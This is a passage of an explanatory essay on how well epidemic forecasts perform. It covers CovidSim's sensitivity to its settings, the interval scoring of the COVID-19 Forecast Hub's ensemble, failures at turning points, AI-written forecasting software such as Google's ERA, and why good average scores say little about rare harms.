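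When an outbreak grows exponentially, we should expect some amplification of changes in its growth rate. An outbreak that grows at 0.20 per day becomes about 400 times as large in 30 days. At 0.22 per day it becomes about 735 times as large, so a 10 percent increase in the rate makes the outbreak 82 percent larger.

The choice of settings could make a large difference to a policymaker. At its default settings, the model predicted that deaths under looser control would reach 50,000 after about 600 days. With other plausible settings, it predicted that they would reach 50,000 in less than 200 days.

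Even so, neither range captured the recorded British deaths well. Both simulated epidemics started too slowly. The model clearly predicted too few deaths under tighter control and came closer under looser control.

CovidSim did not explicitly represent spread within hospitals and care homes, which caused a significant fraction of British infections, and varying its 19 parameters could not add it. The model also lacked face masks and contact tracing. But the poor match does not prove that the structure was at fault, because Edeling and colleagues also held R₀ and the start of the epidemic fixed within each scenario. They had tried to remove bias by adjusting the intensive care thresholds, without much success, and expected adjusting R₀ and the start date to work better. The original Imperial report had not claimed to predict the death count of the following months. Its main conclusion was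 that the country would need several measures at once.

### Scoring a forecast hub

A single model's error is little evidence of how well ensembles perform. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect many models' forecasts in a common format. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the hub had more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

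*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The 28 included the hub's own ensemble and a baseline that predicted no change from the latest week, with a margin of error based on past changes.

Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which define a median and 11 intervals around it. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is

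IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·max(l − y, 0) + (2/α)·max(y − u, 0)

The interval score adds the width of a forecast interval to a penalty for any outcome below or above it, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent interval of 40 to 60 deaths, and 30 people die. The score is 20 for the width plus 4 × 10 for the miss, or 60. An interval of 20 to 80 would have contained the outcome but also scored 60, because of its width. For a 95 percent interval, each death between the outcome and the interval adds 40 points. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores of a forecast's 11 intervals with the error of its median.

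The ensemble ranked first. The table shows its results with those of some other models, with the WIS expressed relative to the baseline and adjusted for the difficulty of the forecasts each model made:

| Model | Relative WIS | Outcomes in 95% interval | Outcomes in 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
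| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

For most of the period, the ensemble took the median of the models' forecasts at each quantile. More complex ways of combining them, similar to stacking, were slightly more accurate but less consistent. The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was in the top half more than three quarters of the time. This is a good reason to combine models when nobody knows which one to trust.

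Some of the best individual models represented transmission, while others mostly extrapolated trends. A good score over a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism.

Accuracy fell as the forecast horizon lengthened. Across teams, four-week forecasts had about 76 percent more error than one-week forecasts. For most models, the share of outcomes inside the prediction intervals changed little between those horizons because the intervals widened. Two teams made 20-week forecasts for all 50 states, and these had 2.9 to 4 times the error of their one-week forecasts. At these longer horizons, the share of outcomes inside the 95 percent intervals tended to stay level or fall, and the largest added scoring penalties came from underestimating possible increases.

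The forecasts were also worse at times than the averages suggest. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained fewer than 80 percent of outcomes. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

### Failure at turning points

Forecasts of reported cases did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. At state level, only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline. The ensemble was one of the seven, but the share of reported case counts that fell within its 95 percent intervals dropped below 50 percent as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. In November 2020, this was true even of its forecasts for the following week.

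CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95 percent interval for most places at every horizon.

Forecasters of deaths had an advantage because cases rise before deaths do, while the usual health data include no comparable early sign of a rise in cases. The models also had a structural gap, since only three of the 26 evaluated assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Forecasts of a clear increase were most common at the peak.

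Weighting the models by past performance did no better than the hub's simple median. One outside team with hand-picked weights, LNQ-ens1, had the best results on most measures, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

### Errors that models share

A simple example shows why the ensemble could do well on average and still fail at these moments. Suppose 1,000 people enter hospital in each of two weeks. Model A tends to predict 100 too many and model B 100 too few. The second week is a turning point at which people have become less careful, and because neither model represents behaviour, both predictions are a further 200 too low:

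| | Steady week | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Actual admissions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model A | 1,100 | 900 |
| Model B | 900 | 700 |
| Average | 1,000 | 800 |

Averaging cancels the errors of 100 because they have opposite signs, but leaves the shared error of 200. Adding a hundred more models with the same gap would not reduce the shared error, as with the related climate models. The two models' forecasts differ by 200 in both weeks, so the size of their disagreement gives no advance sign of the turning point.

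Changing how the intervals are combined can help a little. Suppose each model gives a 95 percent interval of 150 on either side of its prediction. Averaging the endpoints at the turning point gives 650 to 950, which misses the outcome. Averaging the two probability distributions (a linear pool) gives roughly 575 to 1,025 if both are normal. This interval barely contains the outcome, and only because the models happened to disagree.

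*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares these methods on two seasons of US flu admissions. The 95 percent intervals of the linear pools contained 96 percent of outcomes, compared with 81 percent for the median of the quantiles and 78 percent for their mean. The linear pools also had better WIS values than the other two methods, but three individual models scored better still.

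### Forecasting programs written by AI

If the weakness comes from what the models have in common, a search that writes many new models might find a better one. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) tested Google's system for this, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. A language model rewrites a forecasting program, and software runs and scores the result. ERA keeps every version in a tree and chooses which to revise next by balancing each version's score against how often it has already been tried.

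For COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, ERA used the preceding six weeks to select a program for each forecasting period. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. But the test was retrospective and gave ERA the data as they stood on May 1, 2025. Hospitals often correct their figures after the first report, so the human teams had less accurate data when they made their forecasts.

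Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced virtually all of ERA's gain over the ensemble to later corrections to the data. The two were equally good when the latest figure was later revised by at most 1 percent, but ERA's score was 31 percent better when the revision exceeded 25 percent. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total difference. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, a study of flu forecasts, avoids this leakage when setting its ensembles' weights because it scores the component models on the data available when each forecast was submitted.

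The next test took place in real time. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) entered a revised system in the 2025–26 hubs for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). It submitted its forecasts before the outcomes, so it could not benefit from later corrections. Bracher and Funk note that it topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. In September 2026, CDC published its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) of forecasts from academic, industry and government teams. Shamsi (2026) reported in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model was the best at forecasting flu admissions.

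This is much stronger evidence than the retrospective result, and it shows that an AI system can write forecasting models that outperform those of expert teams. One season is still a short record, though, and a model's rank can change a lot between seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the flu model InfluPaint came first of 36 on absolute WIS in 2024–25, but 11th on relative WIS. It had ranked ninth of 17 by the size of its errors in 2022–23 and near the bottom in 2023–24. Its developers had improved it before the 2024–25 season, so the rise may not be due entirely to luck.

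### New structures, recombined ones or better fitting

The retrospective study gives some indication of where ERA's gains came from. Aygün and colleagues had ERA rebuild eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions, and six of the rebuilt versions scored better than the originals. The improvement seems to come from better implementation and fitting, since the basic method was the same. But the rebuilt versions probably benefited from the corrected data too, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

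ERA also produced hybrids, including one that combined a model of disease transmission with a statistical model that extrapolates recent admissions. Over a three-week test period, 14 strategies beat the hub's ensemble. Ten were hybrids, one was a rebuilt model, and three came from ideas that other AI tools had proposed.

The hybrids' advantage over the models they combined is less clear. Of 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both parent models, but about a third, or nearly nine, would do so by chance if hybrids were generally no better or worse than their parents. ERA also wrote the parent models, so corrected data should not bias this comparison.

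The search itself seems to help, but how much depends on the language model. On a flu task, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a WIS of 72.7 with ERA's tree search, compared with 92.4 for the best of 1,000 separate attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were almost equal, at 84.6 and 85.0. These scores come from the validation data that guided the search, so they may overstate the gain on new data.

For the real-time season, the developers switched from selecting one program to combining several. The system produced models that used different methods, and their ensemble matched or beat the official ensembles. Some of the improvement may therefore come from averaging. None of these results shows that the AI discovered a transmission mechanism that epidemiologists had missed. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictive software from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes.

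### From weekly scores to rare harms

If a model's 95 percent intervals contain only 31 percent of outcomes, nobody should rely on its stated probabilities in a safety case. The hub's ensemble did far better on deaths, but outcomes still fell outside its 95 percent intervals about twice as often as they should have. For cases, outcomes fell outside the intervals more than ten times as often as they should have while the large waves were growing. Forecasts for many states also missed in the same weeks, so a safety argument could not treat the misses as independent.

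Good average scores provide little evidence about rare outcomes. The hub's death forecasts stopped at the 99th percentile. Suppose two forecasts agree up to that point, but one puts the remaining 1 percent of probability just above it and the other puts it on a catastrophic number of deaths. They get the same WIS whatever happens. A different score could distinguish them, but only a long record would show which was right. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance each week, a 79-week record has a 92 percent chance of missing it. Data from 50 states add less than they seem to, because the same few waves passed through all of them.

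Forecast intervals that reflect the real uncertainty can also be too wide to support a guarantee. According to Xinhua's *美国本流感季感染病例已超460万例* (2026), US hospitals reported 13,682 flu admissions in the week ending November 21, 2026, and CDC's forecast for the week ending December 12 ranged from 10,900 to 41,400. A hospital can use that range to plan staffing, but not to guarantee that admissions will stay below 30,000.

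The hubs also collect forecasts of what will happen given whatever governments and the public do, while a safety proof depends on the effect of a particular action. A model that extrapolates hospital admissions can score well for years without representing the effect of closing schools. CovidSim represents that effect, but weekly forecasts test that part of the model only when schools close, and other things usually change at the same time.
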